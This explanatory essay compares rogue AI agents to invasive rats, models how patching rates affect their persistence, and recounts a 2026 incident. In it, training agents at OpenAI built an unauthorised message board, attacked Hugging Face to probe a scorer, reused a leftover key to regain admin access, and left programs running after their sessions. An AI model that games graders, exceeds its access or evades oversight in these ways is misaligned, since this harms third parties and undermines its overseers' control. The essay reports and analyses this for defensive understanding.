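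People would rarely have to shut down a whole system to remove a rogue agent. A hospital can isolate one server while the others keep running, or move its work to a clean machine overnight. If necessary, an organisation can disconnect from the internet for a while. *AI doesn't need a mind to run amok* (Azhar, 2026) describes how some did this in November 1988, when a worm written by a graduate student, Robert Morris, infected about 6,000 computers, a tenth of the internet at the time, within a day. Many of the computers failed under the load, and some institutions stayed offline for days. Disconnecting would be much more disruptive now. However, the 2024 outage spread so widely because a few companies supply software to so many machines, and those companies can also send security updates to all of them.

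Neglected devices are a bigger problem. The owner of a cheap TV box seldom updates it and has no reason to inspect it while it still plays films. An agent that made the box use an extra 5 watts continuously would add about $8 a year to the owner's electricity bill, at 18 cents per kilowatt-hour. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* reports that Kimwolf, a criminal network of hijacked devices, included more than 1.8 million Android devices in 2025. Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI* lists vacuum cleaners, lawn mowers and fridges as other possible targets, though most of these probably have too little memory to run a capable model.

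Ordinary malware can survive on neglected machines for a long time. In October 2008, a month before the Conficker worm appeared, Microsoft fixed the weakness that the worm first used. Conficker still infected millions of Windows computers, and more than ten years later it was still on hundreds of thousands.

But ten years is much less than two centuries, and hardware wears out. If 1.8 million vulnerable TV boxes last five years on average, with the same risk of failure at any age, and nobody sells new ones with the same weakness, about 33,000 would be left after 20 years and about one after 72. Neglected devices can host agents for centuries only if people keep making insecure ones. People have done so for as long as such devices have existed, but laws or better default settings could change that.

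Agents might also return to machines that people had cleaned, as rats from a warehouse return to the bakery next door. They could use the same weakness again, or a password they had copied earlier. Wiping the disk wouldn't prevent either, but if the owner also fixes the weakness and changes the passwords before reconnecting the machine, the agent has to find another way in. A capable agent may find one, but defenders can also use AI to look for weaknesses, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face attack.

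Finally, people might tolerate agents that do useful work. A small firm could keep paying for an agent that answers its customers well and never ask what else the agent does. An agent isn't rogue if both the developer and the machine's owner know about it and allow it, so tolerance matters mainly when people don't understand what they are allowing.

A useful agent might not stay useful for long, because developers release better models every few months. Newer agents might also drive out older ones, as brown rats did to black rats. Mint's *A user’s guide to the universe of rogue AI bots* describes a UK government test in which two agents were using the same access to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. One left a text file proposing rules so that both could continue. This worked for a time, but later one agent locked the other out. Such rivalry could shorten how long any one type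 of agent lasted, but people would still have agents on their machines, just as householders in 1800 still had rats.

### How much patching would be enough

The balance between spreading and cleaning depends on their rates. The Levins model, which earlier described rats in a town's buildings, can also describe agents on a network. In the long run, the share of machines with agents on them is

$$p^{*} = h - \frac{e}{c}.$$

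Here *h* is the share of machines that are vulnerable, *e* is the rate at which people clear occupied machines, and *c* is the rate at which agents spread.

Suppose *c* = 1 and *e* = 0.5 per month, so agents stay on a machine for two months on average. If every machine is vulnerable, agents occupy half of them in the long run. If owners patch 60% of the machines, 40% are vulnerable and the formula gives −0.1, which means the agents die out.

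The agents would not disappear immediately. If they occupied half the machines and owners then cleaned and patched 60% at random, agents would still be on 20% of all machines. That share would take about 20 months to fall to 1%, and about nine years to fall to one in a million.

| Situation | *h* | *c* per month | *e* per month | Machines occupied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All machines are vulnerable | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
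| Patching leaves 40% vulnerable | 0.4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% |
| The same patching, but agents spread faster | 0.4 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 26% |
| The same patching, but people rarely clean the other machines | 0.4 | 1 | 0.05 | 35% |

With *c* = 3.5, a small population of agents on a fully vulnerable network would double about once a week. With the same *c*, the agents would die out only if owners patched machines until fewer than one in seven was vulnerable.

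Neglect could matter as much as speed. People probably don't check the machines they don't patch. If agents stay on each of those machines for 20 months instead of two, they end up on seven out of every eight. A company that measured how quickly it cleaned its well-kept servers could therefore badly underestimate how long agents would last elsewhere.

All these rates are invented, because nobody has measured them for rogue AI agents. The share of vulnerable machines can also change much faster than the share of buildings that suit rats. One security update can protect millions of identical machines overnight, and a newly discovered weakness can expose them again.

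### What happened at OpenAI

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the best-documented case of agents acting together without permission. According to OpenAI's technical report, it began on 12 May, when an agent in a training run could not get a file it needed and left a note for other agents on an internal server that supplied software packages. Other agents found notes like this and added their own, and the server became a message board.

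People noticed parts of this well before they stopped it. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the board. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff traced the activity to agents in a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. They knew the agents were using the server as a message board, but advised that the test did not need to stop.

The agents then overloaded the server, which failed late on 4 July. They had ruined the server they were using, a little like the cordgrass that trapped too much sediment. OpenAI took it offline the next day. The board had lasted 54 days. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), rebuilding the server wiped the board only as a side effect, because the managers who handled the failure had not grasped the board's significance.

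OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and agents started a new board the next day. These agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained while the first board was active. The first board's messages were gone, but the model may have learned from that period to look for other agents and leave them notes.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, investigated with help from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the new board by 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They were trying to find out how an automated scorer would judge their work, mostly because they had tasks they couldn't solve. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from a set of 198 that none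 of its models had ever solved.

The group could continue even when individual agents stopped. About ten hours after the board began, a new agent found it, and the founder gave the newcomer a summary of its research. The newcomer later organised the work of hundreds of others. Some agents set up programs to send information to the board after their own runs ended.

The attack seems to have ended for several reasons. Message traffic peaked on 11 July. Around the start of 12 July, many agents stopped at the same time, including all the main coordinators that METR identified. METR doesn't know why. The agents had also failed to learn much about the scorer. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July, and traffic on the board fell sharply by the end of that day. Agents kept using OpenAI's systems without permission until responders disabled the board on 20 July, 12 days after it began.

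Agents also got back into a system that people thought they had secured. On 19 July, agents running a different model found a key that earlier agents had left on the server and used it to regain administrator access. This set off the alert that led OpenAI to connect its agents with the attack.

OpenAI acted quickly once it understood what was happening. Early on 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and soon began rebuilding the affected systems. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work with that family of models and locked away the weights. They had missed one little-used version, which they found and shut down on 29 July.

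The incident supports two premises of the case for entrenchment. Staff let the agents' test continue because they did not see the danger, and agents regained access with something earlier agents had left behind. But the agents depended on OpenAI to run their model, so OpenAI could stop them once it decided to. They also don't seem to have been trying to last. METR found agents that volunteered for experiments likely to make them fail their own tasks, and some crashed their own runs doing so. Agents that tried to stay hidden might have lasted longer.

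### Are they "here to stay"?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Yoshua Bengio and a large group of experts published in February 2026, considered whether AI systems could operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. The experts concluded that current systems lacked the abilities to do this but were getting better at relevant skills, such as working autonomously.

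Since then, agents at OpenAI have worked together for weeks without permission, and agents in tests have copied themselves between machines. The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* reports that OpenAI disclosed six more incidents in September. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us*, which covers the cases known by early August, reports that agents broke out of a closed system only in the Hugging Face attack. In the other cases, testers had given the agents internet access, sometimes by mistake. In every case, people took at least several days to notice the unwanted behaviour, and sometimes weeks or months.

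None of these agents is known to have survived a serious effort to remove it. Sourbut (2026) still described full escape as hypothetical in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* in October, although agents had already broken into and out of computer systems. The experts' conclusion therefore still seems right, but it is less reassuring than it was in February.

Zhou and Freeman, who ran Anthropic's replication tests, advise people to secure their devices and prepare for a world in which replicators are "here to stay". They don't claim to know what form the replicators would take, but possibilities include a slow "digital slime mold" spread across poorly protected devices, a model that breaks into data centres quickly, and one that cheats people out of computing credits.

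Tom's Guide's *Anthropic warns AI could soon self-replicate across everyday smart devices* reports that the main worry is that a population spread over many devices has no central point that people could switch off. This would make removal harder but not impossible. People removed all the rats from South Georgia, although that population had no central point either. Thousands of TV boxes of the same design may even have something close to a central off switch, if their manufacturer can update them remotely.

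Securing devices is a sensible precaution, since it would also help against ordinary criminals. But the prediction behind the advice goes well beyond the evidence, which comes from tests that The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* describes as simplified. Anthropic also sells access to closed models, which compete with the open-weight models it tested, so it would be useful for other groups to repeat the work.

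IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* quotes a stronger prediction from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who warned in September that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents could be able to take over the internet with a "persistent botnet". When computer failures hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US aviation authority in November, some people wondered whether superintelligent AI was responsible. Investigations pointed instead to a shortage of network capacity, a software bug and the installation of a router. Such failures are common, so they are poor evidence that rogue agents are at large.

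Sceptics think people have misread the Hugging Face attack. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Gulf News that the agents did what OpenAI had trained them to do, in a test system with very lax security. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security firm SentinelOne who also advises OpenAI, called the attack an example of negligence, not of an extremely capable AI going rogue.

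The sceptics may well be right that negligence is the cause, but it is also one of the main reasons that rats persist, and people will probably always neglect some computers. The sceptics' argument still suggests that better security would help a great deal, at least where someone is responsible for it.

AI companies are well placed to look for misbehaving agents because they keep records. Anthropic has agreed to give METR access to transcripts from before and after its own security incidents, for an initial period of eight weeks. Nobody keeps such records for a TV box in someone's home. If rogue agents do last for years, they are more likely to do so on neglected devices than at the AI companies that made them.

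### Which traits agents share with lasting invaders

In the table, "shared" means that agents clearly have the trait. "Partly shared" means that they have shown only some of it, or only under favourable conditions, and "absent" means that nobody has yet shown that agents have it.

| Trait | AI agents | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Living off what people provide | Shared | Agents need human-built computers and power |
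| Changing behaviour in a new place | Shared | Agents have worked out how to use unfamiliar machines |
| Using many habitats | Partly shared | Small models can run on many devices, but the most capable ones need powerful hardware |
| Fast reproduction | Partly shared | Some agents have copied themselves, but onto machines with weak defences |
| Returning after removal | Partly shared | Agents rebuilt their message board at OpenAI, but only after OpenAI restarted its tests |
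| Evolving resistance to control | Absent | Agents can pass on notes, but no test has shown harder-to-remove agents replacing others |
| Many separate populations | Absent | Suitable devices exist, but nobody has found self-sustaining populations on them |
| Living without people in some places | Absent | Agents have no wild habitat, unlike some rats and mice |
| Maintaining their own bodies | Absent | A rat can heal a wound, but an agent can't repair a broken chip |
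| Lasting for centuries | Absent | The agents' longest-lived message board at OpenAI lasted 54 days |
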